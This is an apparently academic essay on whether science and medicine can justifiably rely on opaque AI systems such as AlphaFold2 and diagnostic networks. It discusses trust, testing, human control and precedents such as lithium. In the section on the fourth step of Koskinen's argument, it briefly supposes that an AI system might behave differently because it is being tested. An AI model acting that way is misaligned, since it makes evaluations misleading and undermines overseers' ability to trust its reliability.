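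A laboratory can document a neural network more fully than it can document a person. It can keep the training data, the code, the weights and every input, so that others can rerun the network and get the same output. But the record will not contain details that a reader can recognise as the source of a mistake, as a chemist's notes do when they include the heating rate.

### Trust and reliance

The necessary trust view depends on a distinction that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in 1986 between trust, which can be betrayed, and reliance, which can only be disappointed. A scientist who relies on a thermometer is disappointed if it reads two degrees too high, but she is betrayed if a colleague she trusts invents the readings. She can demand an explanation from the colleague, blame him and refuse to work with him again, and knowing this gives him a reason to be careful.

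Some philosophers use a weaker notion of trust, on which a climber can trust a rope. Koskinen sets this aside because it describes the climber's attitude but leaves open whether the attitude is justified. She thinks scientists need the stronger kind of trust because a colleague might commit fraud, work carelessly or steal ideas, and because he makes value judgements that others cannot see. If he counts abnormal cells, for example, he must decide how odd a cell has to look to count as abnormal. Like whoever sets the threshold for a sepsis alarm, he is weighing false alarms against missed disease, and anyone who uses his counts has to trust his choice.

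Scientists have long used instruments that they don't understand. A biologist may be unable to explain her electron microscope, but on the necessary trust view she is still trusting people, namely the engineers who can explain it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* similarly says that the developer of a published algorithm often understands it deeply, including when it is safe to use, and that other scientists depend on that understanding. It notes an exception for systems such as large language models, whose developers understand the rules by which the system learns but not the final result.

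Koskinen's argument generalises this exception:

1. Scientists depend on work that they cannot check themselves.
2. Such dependence is acceptable only if someone understands the work, answers for it and deserves trust.
3. Nobody fully understands an essentially opaque AI system, so nobody can answer for it in the required way.
4. The system cannot answer for itself, because it is not an agent that can take responsibility.
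5. So the necessary trust view cannot account for science that depends on such systems.

The third step requires the AI to be opaque to everyone, including its developers. Boge and Paul Grünke use a separate term, "fundamentally opaque", for a process whose relevant elements nobody can know in full.

Koskinen's conclusion is about a theory of science. She says that philosophers lack an account that fits both the use of opaque systems and the role of trust. She does not say that scientists should stop using these systems or that the outputs are false. One could therefore accept all her reasoning up to the last step and decide that the theory needs to change.

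To show what can go wrong, she describes a 2018 experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, brightly coloured patch that makes image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else is in the photograph. A researcher would notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but might well miss it if the classifier confused two species of gull for an equally bad reason. Nobody could tell the researcher in advance when to expect such a mistake.

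One possible solution is to treat the scientist and the system as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that a tool can become part of a person's mind without the person monitoring it, much as people use their memories without knowing how memory works. Koskinen replies that researchers do not accept memory so easily, since historians check recollections against other evidence. A scientist who uses a familiar instrument without thinking can also stop when a result looks odd and explain how the instrument works, or find someone who can, but she cannot do either with an essentially opaque system.

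### How scientists test AlphaFold2

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) rejects the second step. He argues that scientists may rely on an opaque system if trustworthy researchers have convincingly shown by experiment that it is reliable in the context at hand. Scientists must therefore still trust the people who tested the system, but those people need not understand how it works. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

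A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape helps determine what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold2 predicts it from the protein's amino acid sequence. It compares the sequence with those of related proteins, makes an initial estimate of which parts of the chain lie close together, and repeatedly refines this into a set of positions for the atoms. Its developers trained it mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that scientists had solved. They can describe its overall architecture in detail, but nobody has translated its learned weights into general rules of folding.

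Since 1994, the CASP competition has tested methods for predicting protein structures every two years. According to The Decoder's *CASP15*, entrants predict structures that other scientists have worked out by experiment but not yet published, so entrants cannot look up the answers and their systems cannot have memorised them. Assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold2 predicted about 70 of nearly 100 structures as accurately as an experiment would have. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entrant.

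AlphaFold2 also estimates its own accuracy for each amino acid, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scale comes from a measure that assessors use when they know the true structure. For an amino acid with 40 others within 15 ångströms, for example, they count how many of those 40 distances the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. Counts of 24, 32, 36 and 40 correspond to 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%, which average to a score of 82.5. When the structure is unknown, AlphaFold2 predicts what this score would be. Users generally treat a predicted score above 90 as very reliable and avoid interpreting regions below 50, many of which have no fixed shape in nature.

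Another score estimates how far one part of the protein may be misplaced relative to another. If a flexible link joins two compact parts, the predicted shape of each part may be excellent while their predicted arrangement is little better than a guess. A researcher designing a drug to fit between them would need to check this second score, because the first could exceed 90 throughout both parts even if their predicted arrangement was wrong.

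Scientists have since studied what AlphaFold2's low confidence scores mean. In *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish three types of low-scoring region without interpreting the network's weights. "Near-predictive" regions may be almost right, "pseudostructure" looks misleadingly like part of a real protein, and "barbed wire" does not look like protein at all. A biologist who discarded every low-scoring region would therefore lose some useful predictions.

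However, the scores are not independent evidence, because they come from the same opaque network as the structures. Scientists have reason to believe the scores only because they can check them against experiments, for instance by testing whether regions with a predicted score of 90 actually score about 90 on average. They cannot do this directly where no experimental structures exist. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that the errors of scientific AI are most likely to escape notice where background knowledge is weakest. For example, a misplaced loop in an unstudied protein is much harder to spot than a sixth finger in a generated picture of a hand.

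The choice of test proteins can greatly affect a system's score. Suppose a system gets 95% of structures right for proteins with many known relatives and 40% for the rest. If nine out of ten test proteins have many known relatives, the system will score 89.5%, but a laboratory that studied only proteins without many known relatives would find it wrong 60% of the time.

Ortmann can accept this, since he asks for reliability in a given context. But scientists must then decide whether a new protein belongs to a context that the tests covered, and knowing something about how the system works helps them do so. Because AlphaFold2 compares related sequences, users have reason to be cautious about its predictions for a protein with few known relatives. This knowledge is far from the full understanding that Koskinen's third step concerns, but it lets people argue about where a test result applies.

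AlphaFold2 seems to refute the second step as a general rule, because scientists have good grounds for relying on many of its predictions although nobody fully understands how it arrived at them. But it is an unusually favourable case. Experiments can measure the positions of a protein's atoms, and comparing the predictions with those measurements depends little on anyone's values. To test a network that sorted cells into normal and abnormal, people would first have to label the cells, and the labels would reflect their judgements about how odd a cell must look to count as abnormal. A high score would show that the network agreed with the labellers, but not that the labellers had struck the right balance between false alarms and missed disease.

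### Predictive success without principles

So much success might already seem to give scientists a reason to believe that AlphaFold2 has captured how proteins are built. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an influential version of the argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Some philosophers extend this argument to AI systems, replacing the truth of a theory with the accuracy of a system's internal representations. If AlphaFold2 misrepresented proteins throughout, its successful predictions would be very hard to explain.

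The strength of this argument depends on how common accurate systems are to begin with. Suppose 50 out of 200 systems represent their subject accurately, and that 90% of the accurate ones predict well, compared with 10% of the others. Then 45 accurate systems and 15 inaccurate ones predict well, so a system that predicts well has a 75% chance of being accurate. If only 10 of the 200 were accurate, 9 accurate and 19 inaccurate systems would predict well, and the chance would fall to 32%. Even a sound version of the argument would support only the claim that AlphaFold2 represents proteins accurately. It would not show how, so it would give a biologist nothing to examine when she doubted a particular structure.

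Many scientists find this uncomfortable. *Starting at Go* compares AlphaFold to Kepler's laws, which predicted the orbits of the planets accurately before Newton found the principles behind them. On this comparison, biology has the predictions but not yet the principles. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) traces the difficulty to three plausible claims that cannot all be true: that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, that predictions count as scientific knowledge only if they are derivable from established principles, and that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. It gives up the last claim, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that a community can have scientific knowledge without any individual having it. Hardwig considered a similar option for the paper with 99 authors, but in that case each piece of the work had an author who could explain it.

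In practice, biologists have demanded access more than explanation. According to *Scientific slop*, researchers had cited AlphaFold nearly 50,000 times and used it in their everyday work, but they protested when DeepMind restricted access to the next version, AlphaFold 3. DeepMind released the code only after the community pressured it. The protesters were defending reproducibility, the ability of others to repeat and check the work. The episode is evidence of which forms of scrutiny biologists refuse to give up, but it does not settle whether they should ask for more.

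### Who can answer for an opaque system?

Ortmann relies on people who can answer for the tests. Others think that people can answer for the system itself, which would undermine Koskinen's third step. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, agrees with Koskinen that science needs trust between people. But he distinguishes two things that taking responsibility for a system might require, a full understanding of how it works internally and the ability to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Developers of opaque systems lack this understanding but can have this control, which Peters thinks is enough.

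He compares a developer with the parent of a three-year-old. If the child throws a stone and breaks a window, the parent is usually liable, even though the parent may have no idea why the child threw it and the child's brain is more complex than any existing AI system. The comparison shows that people can be liable for what they do not understand, but not that they can vouch for it. A journal would not accept the child's report of a rare bird just because the parent had taken responsibility for the child.

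Koskinen draws a similar distinction in her 2024 rejoinder, which Peters quotes at length. She agrees that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for their systems, but argues that they cannot take informed epistemic responsibility, because they cannot explain on request why the system classified a particular item as it did. If developers cannot explain this, she argues, nobody can guarantee that the value judgements built into the classifications are acceptable.

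Peters's second example is harder to answer. Researchers' minds are opaque too, even to the researchers. A scientist who classifies images may respond to features she has never noticed, and the reasons she gives afterwards may be rationalisations. If answering for a conclusion required knowing everything that produced it, no scientist could do so, and by Koskinen's standard nobody could trust scientists.

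In her original paper, Koskinen had already replied that a scientific justification need not describe the thinking that led to a claim. A chemist may think of a structure in a dream and then support it with measurements that anyone can examine, and it does not matter that nobody understands the dream. Koskinen fears that there may be no such independent justification for the output of an opaque system, only a rough reconstruction of what the system did.

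Whether people are better off depends on the type of claim. The chemist can point to her measurements, but sometimes a person's trained judgement is itself the evidence. A botanist may sort leaves into species by eye without being able to list all the features she uses. Her colleagues then check her training and compare her classifications with those of other botanists, much as they would test a neural network. Peters describes a neuroradiologist who supports a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques on a scan and citing her training and past accuracy. If these are adequate public reasons, he argues, an opaque system with a good explanation method could in principle supply similar ones.

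The two cases still differ when something goes wrong. Two botanists who disagree about a leaf can look at it together, discover that one of them had been ignoring the veins, and agree to classify leaves differently in future. Peters accepts that current explanation programs cannot regulate a system's later behaviour in this way, but points out that developers can do so by retraining it. This brings a person back into the process, but usually one who knows more about networks than about botany. Retraining may also change classifications that nobody had questioned.

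In addition to reliability, Peters wants developers to work with scientific experts, monitor their systems, and check with several methods that the explanations of outputs are sufficiently faithful. Since some uncertainty will remain, he suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees. On that view, a developer who knows the training data, the test results and the common failures can answer for a system to a considerable extent, even if she cannot say why it produced a particular output. This seems a better description of scientific responsibility than an all-or-nothing standard, but it leaves open how much responsibility is enough for a given claim.

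Koskinen's fourth step, that the system cannot answer for itself, is about accountability, so it isn't undermined just because a language model can now defend its conclusions and respond to objections. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) points out that current AI systems have no reputation at stake and cannot be sanctioned as members of a scientific community are, although their developers can be held to account. It allows that future systems might take part in the practices by which scientists answer for their claims. Even then, it would keep human checks for as long as nobody can confirm the systems' reliability and aims without relying on AI. Aims also matter for Ortmann's proposal. If an AI system could behave differently because it is being tested, as a colleague might but a thermometer does not, its test results would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary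 use.

### Suggestions and findings

Koskinen limits her argument to cases where an opaque system helps to justify a claim. She agrees with the philosopher Eamon Duede, who argued in 2023 that opacity does no harm when scientists use a system only to suggest what to investigate and then establish the result by other means. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they support them. Coming from a dream or a neural network does not make an idea any worse.

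One of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, which mathematicians describe by its geometric and algebraic properties. Alex Davies and colleagues suspected that the two kinds of property were connected but did not know how. In work published in 2021, they trained a network to predict an algebraic property, called the signature, from a list of geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, which suggested that a connection existed. They then measured how much each input contributed to the network's accuracy and found that three geometric properties contributed most.

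The mathematicians formed a conjecture from these three properties, but it was wrong. They constructed knots that violated it, revised it and proved the revised version. The proof does not mention the network, so a reader who distrusts neural networks can still check every step. The false first conjecture supports Duede's claim particularly well, because it shows that the mathematicians could reject what the network had led them to believe.

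If they had instead published the network's prediction for a particular knot as that knot's signature, the output would have been the finding. A reader who asked why it was correct would have learned only that the network is right about 78% of the time. Duede accepts that opacity is a problem in such cases, and argues in separate work that scientists can be justified in believing a deep network is reliable, but on grounds new to philosophy.

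Biologists use AlphaFold2 in both ways. In X-ray crystallography, scientists fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and record how strongly they scatter in each direction. These measurements lack information called the phases, which is needed to reconstruct the structure. One way to recover the phases is to start from a model that closely resembles the real protein, and AlphaFold2 can supply one. If its prediction is badly wrong, the calculation will usually fail or produce a structure that fits the measurements poorly, so the experiment tests the prediction that helped to interpret it. But if a biologist uses a predicted structure to decide which part of a protein a drug should target, without doing an experiment first, she is treating the prediction as a finding and may not test it until much later, when the drug works or fails.

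Laboratories could not close this gap by testing every prediction, because AlphaFold's public database contains more than 200 million predicted structures, far more than they could determine by experiment. Peters adds that the boundary between discovery and justification is not always sharp. Whatever its origin, a speculation can sometimes strengthen a hypothesis by connecting evidence that had seemed unrelated, and he thinks an opaque system's output could do the same.

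Independent tests also don't make an AI's suggestions entirely harmless, because they can catch a bad suggestion but not the absence of a good one. If a network had given the knot researchers a misleadingly low accuracy, they might have dropped the idea, leaving no conjecture for anyone to criticise. The critics in Longino's account can only object to assumptions that appear somewhere in the work. When scientists use an opaque system to choose which hypotheses receive attention, some of its influence is on what they never examine.

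### Control over the research process

The effect of AI on what scientists choose to study is part of a broader question about control. In 2009 Humphreys wrote that computational science pushes people away from the centre of the production of knowledge. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, examines this worry by setting out two conditions for human control of research. He adapts them from work on autonomous weapons:

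- **Tracking:** a method, instrument or model must respond to the standards that scientists in the field accept, and they must be able to establish that it does.
- **Tracing:** at least one scientist must be able to understand, in terms the field accepts, how it produced its result.

Ratti illustrates tracking and tracing with the polymerase chain reaction, a standard method for copying a stretch of DNA. Tracking holds if each step, from separating the strands to building the copies, follows biologists' current standards. Tracing holds if a biologist can say how those steps led to the final product. Both conditions come in degrees, and meeting them makes problems easier to find but does not guarantee a correct result.

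A neural network can fail at both tracking and tracing. If it classifies scans as cancerous by using non-medical information in the image, its outputs do not respond to medical standards, so tracking fails. If researchers cannot work out how changing a few pixels reversed a classification, tracing fails. But Ratti argues that how serious these failures are depends on what scientists are trying to do. In cancer genomics, one aim is to explain how a tumour develops by identifying the molecules involved and how they interact. A large opaque model is of little use for this because biologists cannot match the relations between its variables to relations between molecules. Another aim is to sort tumours into types. Biologists can check the sorting against clinical and laboratory measurements, so tracking remains possible even if the model explains nothing.

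Ratti also objects that Humphreys focuses too much on a network's internal representations. People decide what problem the network should solve, which data to use and what counts as good performance, and these decisions involve values that others can dispute. One of Ratti's examples is a measure that combines precision (*P*), the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of real positives that it finds. The formula is (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*), where β sets how much recall counts relative to precision.

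Suppose one classifier has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and another has the reverse. With β set to 1, both have an F-score of 0.72. With β set to 2, which favours recall, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.82. With β set to 0.5, the scores swap. A biologist who thinks that missing a dangerous type of tumour is worse than a false alarm can argue for setting β to 2 without access to either classifier's weights, and her argument could change which one the laboratory adopts.

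Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, similarly hold that displacement is a matter of degree, and that people still have to create the models, test them and interpret the outputs. This describes much current practice well, but they also make the stronger claim that machine learning cannot take over these tasks. As AI systems do more of the design and testing of other systems, the choices that keep people in control may become AI outputs that someone has to assess.

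Choosing the data and the measure of success also gives people control over the system as a whole, but not over each result. To check the classifier's label for one patient's tumour, the biologist would still need the clinical and laboratory measurements that Ratti describes. Where those were missing or ambiguous, she would have only the classifier's overall track record.

Ratti concludes that humans have real but partial control, because the tools also influence their users' aims. Molecular biologists have traditionally wanted to explain mechanisms. If their most powerful tools are good at classifying tumours but poor at explaining them, biologists may come to favour questions of classification. He thinks all scientific methods probably have some influence of this kind. A field can debate such a change and decide that it is worthwhile, but the change may also happen gradually and without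 debate, as each laboratory chooses the tool that works best for its next project.

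## Do medicine and science already accept what nobody can explain?

Doctors prescribe some treatments that nobody can explain, and patients follow advice from experts whose reasoning they cannot assess. In 2019 Alex John London used precedents like these to argue against a general demand that medical AI be explainable. If he is right, critics of opaque systems may be holding them to a standard that medicine does not meet. The precedents show that a field can accept a result without knowing what causes it, but they are much weaker evidence that it can accept a result whose grounds nobody can question.

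### London's argument

London starts from an ideal of expertise that goes back to Aristotle. Someone with long experience may know that eating chicken keeps people healthy, but not why. A master of medicine also knows the reason, which Aristotle thought was that chicken is a lean meat and lean meat is good for health. London thinks structural engineers come close to this ideal. They know which features of a site and a material affect a bridge, can calculate how a design will behave under load, and can explain their decisions to non-engineers.

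He argues that medicine often falls short of it. He describes many medical decisions in terms critics usually apply to neural networks. They are atheoretic, because no established theory explains why the treatment works, and associationist, because they rest on observed regularities instead of known causes. They are also opaque. A doctor who adjusts a trial's findings for a patient older or sicker than the participants may be unable to say exactly what she is relying on, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust them differently.

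London adds that medical explanations have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the chest muscles and nearby lymph nodes along with the breast, because they believed removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. A woman in Mary's position who asked why she needed the operation would have heard a clear explanation that most surgeons endorsed, but trials eventually showed that the theory behind it was false. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is poor, doctors should care most about whether something works. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because any loss of accuracy harms patients. He would still restrict each system to the tasks researchers have tested it on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

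This is a good argument against treating a plausible explanation as proof. It is a weaker argument that medicine can do without questioning, because surgeons gave up radical mastectomy only after critics had challenged and tested the theory behind it.

### Aspirin and lithium

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Doctors had prescribed it for about 72 years without knowing how it worked, somewhat less than the "nearly a century" that London gives. Aspirin is therefore a precedent for accepting an unexplained treatment only in the years before Vane's discovery.

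Doctors still prescribe lithium, although nobody can fully explain how it works. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania, and the FDA approved it for that use in 1970. Researchers have since found that it affects several enzymes in brain cells, but they have not agreed on which of these effects, if any, stabilises mood. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable. They quote one argument that gives paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery as further examples of unexplained treatments.

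Doctors nevertheless know a good deal about lithium. They can measure its concentration in the blood, and they know that too much is poisonous and that long use can damage the kidneys. They have also tested whether it works. In 1968 the psychiatrists Barry Blackwell and Michael Shepherd suggested that its power to prevent relapses was a myth, because the studies behind the claim had lacked proper controls. Danish researchers responded with a trial in which some patients who were doing well on lithium stayed on it and others were switched to a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. Within five months about half of the placebo group had relapsed, and nobody in the lithium group had.

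Neither side in that dispute knew the mechanism or needed to. Doctors could not defend prescribing lithium if accepted practice required them to know why a treatment works. The dispute was still an ordinary case of deliberative scrutiny, because critics asked for the evidence, objected to it and got better evidence.

### How far a network resembles a drug

The strongest reply to London comes from *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which points out that the doctor who chooses lithium knows the main factors in her decision even if she does not know how the drug works. Her patient has unstable moods, people of his age and sex took part in the trials, and a known proportion of them improved. If she follows an opaque system instead, she cannot say which facts about the patient weighed heavily in its recommendation.

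Blackman and Veerapen answer that the clinician can compare her patient with the people in the system's training data, just as she would compare him with the participants in a trial. That would help her judge whether the system is likely to be accurate for him. She still would not know what the recommendation depended on, because a network trained on thousands of patients his age can give age no weight, or give it great weight for a bad reason.

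The reply is a little unfair to the system's user, however, because it compares a doctor's reasons for prescribing lithium with the basis for a network's output. A doctor who follows the network also has reasons she can state, such as its error rate. But she can't state the rule it uses to match patients to treatments. The rule for lithium is short ("for this illness, try this drug"), so a colleague can object to it or point out an exception.

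A lithium tablet is the same for every patient, and so is a diagnostic network whose weights no longer change. The network produces a new verdict for each patient, but a drug's effects can also differ between patients for reasons that nobody understands. If a drug helps 60 patients out of 100, doctors may have no way of telling beforehand which 40 it won't help. Similarly, if a system is right about 90 patients out of 100, doctors may be unable to tell which 10 it is wrong about.

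But doctors can often identify the 40 after a while because they don't improve, and those patients can stop and try another drug. The 10 wrong verdicts look just like the 90 right ones, and some of them lead to irreversible treatment. If Mary has the operation and stays well, she will never learn whether the hormonal treatment would have worked. The drug analogy therefore fits best when a system recommends a treatment the patient can try and then stop.

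Results also tend to carry over to new settings better for drugs than for AI. Blackman and Veerapen quote an example of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during its development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. They reply that the fault lies in the system and its training data, and that openness about its development would reveal this better than explanations of its outputs. They seem right about the lighting, since a technician could notice it without knowing how the network works.

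Blackman and Veerapen also offer a precedent closer to diagnostic AI. Doctors call a disease "idiopathic" when they do not know its cause, and they diagnose some conditions by ruling out all the others. Since nobody seems to worry that such diagnoses prevent informed consent, Blackman and Veerapen suspect that critics of opaque AI are applying a double standard. Yet a doctor who diagnoses idiopathic lung scarring can point to the scars on a scan. One who diagnoses by exclusion can list what she has ruled out, and her patient can ask about a disease missing from the list. Patients can therefore question the grounds for a diagnosis even when the disease itself is unexplained.

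### Does machine learning do without theory?

London calls neural networks atheoretic, which reflects a common view that they find patterns in data without any prior conception of the subject. Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that this is impossible. Observations alone never determine what to expect in a new case, so anyone who generalises from them has to assume something. "Theory" here means any prior conception of the subject, not only a set of causal laws.

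The "no free lunch" theorems show that if every possible pattern in the world is equally likely, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other on average. Suppose three yes-or-no symptoms divide patients into eight types, and a program is trained on data showing which of the first six types have a disease. There are four possibilities for the other two: both have it, neither does, only the first does, or only the second does. If all four are equally likely, any method will classify one of the two types correctly on average. A program can do better only if the world has some order and the program's assumptions fit that order.

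The developers of AlphaFold2 built many such assumptions into the system. They trained it on data that biologists had organised using their knowledge of proteins, and their measure of error penalised predictions that broke the known geometry of chemical bonds. Andrews contrasts this with a popular way of studying gene activity in single cells, which its advocates present as free of human bias. Biologists compress measurements of thousands of genes into a two-dimensional picture and look for groups of similar cells. In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested the procedure on a shape whose structure they knew. The picture obscured that structure and showed groups that did not exist. People who believe that a method has no assumptions are less likely to notice when its assumptions produce a false result.

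London could accept most of this. His point was that designers do not give a network a causal model of the disease, and they can leave out that model while making many other assumptions. But Andrews's argument shows that a network differs from a remedy found by chance, because the network's builders make choices that others can dispute, as Ratti also stresses. For example, if the builders of Mary's network counted five-year survival as success, an oncologist might object that five years is too soon to show the full benefit of hormonal treatment.

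### The MRI scanner

Most doctors who order MRI scans could not explain in detail how the scanner works. Like the biologist with her electron microscope, they can rely on someone who could, here a medical physicist. The scanner's magnet aligns hydrogen nuclei in the body, radio pulses disturb them, and a computer uses a known calculation to turn the nuclei's signals into an image. If a metal hip joint distorts the image, the physicist can explain that the metal disturbs the magnetic field and say which areas to disregard.

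Engineers can answer fewer questions about a neural network they built than about an MRI scanner. Ferreira observes in *Inscrutable processes* that people wrote the training process but not the algorithm it produced. Radiologists interpret and argue over the images an MRI scanner produces, whereas a network that goes straight from image to diagnosis also does the interpreting.

This contrast is becoming less clear, because some newer scanners use neural networks to reduce noise or to build images from fewer measurements. If such a network removed a small tumour from the image, the physicist could fully explain how the magnet works and still not know why the tumour was missing. Doctors' use of traditional scanners is a precedent for relying on a device that somebody else can explain. Their use of scanners with neural networks cannot settle the question about Mary's network, because the same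 question applies to those scanners.

### The charge of a double standard

If the fair comparison is with the doctor and not with her equipment, opaque AI may look less unusual. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suggest that people hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent humans are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in order to reject it:

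1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. So the concern is mistaken.

Defenders of the first premise often cite experiments on "choice blindness". Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The researchers then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most people did not notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

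Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, places humans in the same category as deep neural networks, because one could in principle describe every operation in either without revealing how they reach their decisions. He argues that explaining a decision by beliefs and goals is often enough, provided the explanation also helps predict what the system will do. For example, one can predict many of a chess program's moves by supposing that it knows the rules and wants to win.

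People accept opacity more readily in humans than in machines because they mistakenly believe they understand how other people decide, according to research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society. This may explain the double standard, but it does not show which standard is wrong. Someone who learned how unreliable people's reasons are might conclude that doctors' decisions need more careful justification, not that machines' decisions need less.

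Günther and Kasirzadeh reject the second premise, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. One is when a device malfunctions because of a technical detail, since nobody can understand the fault without knowing how the device works. Suppose a hospital's new imaging software compresses pictures slightly more than the old version, and a network begins to miss small tumours. Explaining that the network took the tissue to be healthy would be accurate but useless. If a radiologist began missing the same tumours, her colleagues could ask her whether the pictures looked blurred. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without pursuing the point, that humans have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive inspection, while machines have none.

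Peters defends opaque AI in science but disputes the first premise. He argues that giving a reason both reports what went on in one's mind and commits the speaker to act accordingly. A recruiter who says she turned down an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she then hires someone with less, so she has a motive to make the reason true of her later decisions, even if it was not quite true of the first. In follow-up experiments on choice blindness, people who had explained why they preferred a face they had not originally chosen then chose that face when asked again. A related study gave people false feedback about their political opinions. Their views shifted, and the change was still present a week later, especially if they had argued for the opinion that was not theirs.

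Peters concludes only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of algorithms, and he leaves open which are better overall. His point applies well to medicine. If a surgeon recommends an operation to a patient because of the size of the tumour, colleagues can expect her to take that reason into account when she sees another patient with a smaller one. A program that produces explanations for a network does not restrain the network in this way.

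Some participants in the experiments, however, had made up the reasons they later acted on. A surgeon who invents a justification and sticks to it becomes more predictable but no more likely to be right. Her commitment is useful mainly because it gives other people a stable justification to examine and, if necessary, persuade her to abandon.

### Experts and divided labour

Ross thinks that ordinary human reasoners are the wrong comparison, because people already defer to specialists whose reasoning they could not follow even if they heard it. She adapts Hardwig's account of when this is reasonable. On his view, a layperson may defer to an expert if she has not carried out the inquiry herself, could not do so and cannot assess the expert's evidence. Ross turns these into three conditions for using opaque AI where much is at stake:

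- Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale required.
- No transparent model could practically do it.
- Nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available.

She accepts that many existing uses of opaque AI may not meet these conditions. She also thinks a hospital would have reason to prefer a simple risk score to Mary's network if the score performed equally well.

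Patients rely on institutions to tell them who is an expert. Licensing boards admit doctors and can strike them off, and agreement among independent specialists gives patients some assurance that the advice is right. Ross proposes similar arrangements for AI, including the use of several opaque models with different designs and training data. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly in 90% of cases and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 cases, all three will be right in 729 and all three wrong in only 1, so their agreement is excellent evidence that an answer is right. But if a flaw common to their training records causes all three to answer wrongly in the same 80 cases, and only their other errors are independent, an answer on which they agree has about a 91.5% chance of being right, barely higher than the 90% for a single model.

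Licensing boards have also had much longer than opaque AI to show that they work. Ross tentatively suggests measuring a network's experience in epochs instead of years. This is unconvincing, because an epoch is a single pass through the training data, and repeating it doesn't give the network any new cases.

A deeper difference between experts and opaque systems is that other specialists can follow much of an expert's reasoning, even when her patients cannot. Examiners ask a trainee to defend her diagnosis, and they may fail her for reaching the right answer by a bad argument. A board that certified an opaque network could examine its test results and how its makers built it, but could not question it in this way. Patients can trust experts without scrutinising them partly because other experts have already done so.

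Ferreira calls such arrangements a "division of deliberative labour". A child may avoid a stove because she knows that it burns ("knowing conformity") or because her parents told her to ("mere conformity"), and either way she is not burned. Mere conformity lets people benefit from reasoning they could not do themselves, and Ferreira argues that following an inscrutable algorithm can be worthwhile for the same reason. But people who do not know the reason for a piece of advice are bad at judging where else it applies, so a child who knows only the rule about the stove may touch a hot iron.

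The parents, however, know why the stove is dangerous. With an opaque algorithm, there may be nobody who knows the reasons for its advice, and Ferreira accepts that people can then judge it only by its outcomes. He also assumes that the algorithm serves its purpose, since he aims to show that inscrutability alone does not make advice inappropriate. He argues that when an algorithm serves its purpose badly, the people who follow it could not have done better without it. That is often false in medicine, where a doctor can fall back on her own judgement. If a faulty system steers a patient away from a good treatment, the patient may be worse off than if nobody had consulted it.

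### What survives of the argument from precedent

London's argument refutes the view that doctors must know how a treatment works, or that an adviser must be able to fully explain her own thinking. Accepted practice has never required either, so opacity alone cannot justify a general ban on AI systems in medicine. But people could still dispute the evidence for lithium, question a specialist or ask a physicist about a distorted scan. A hospital could fairly cite lithium in defence of a network if outside researchers had been able to examine and criticise the evidence of its accuracy for women like Mary, but not if the manufacturer had kept that evidence secret, even if the network was accurate.

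## Can evidence that a system is reliable stand in for reasons?

A hospital that cites a network's accuracy offers evidence about the system in place of reasons about the patient. According to computational reliabilism, such evidence can be enough to justify belief in the network's output. This is plausible when people have tested the system on many cases like the one in question. But they still have to ask for reasons and weigh objections to decide which cases are alike and which evidence of reliability to count.

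### Process reliabilism and the espresso machine

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Looking at a cup in good light usually leads to true beliefs about the cup, while wishful thinking often leads to false ones. Under this theory, called process reliabilism, people can be justified in believing what they see without understanding how their eyesight works. The theory is vague about how large the share of true beliefs must be, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains, though it is presumably well above half.

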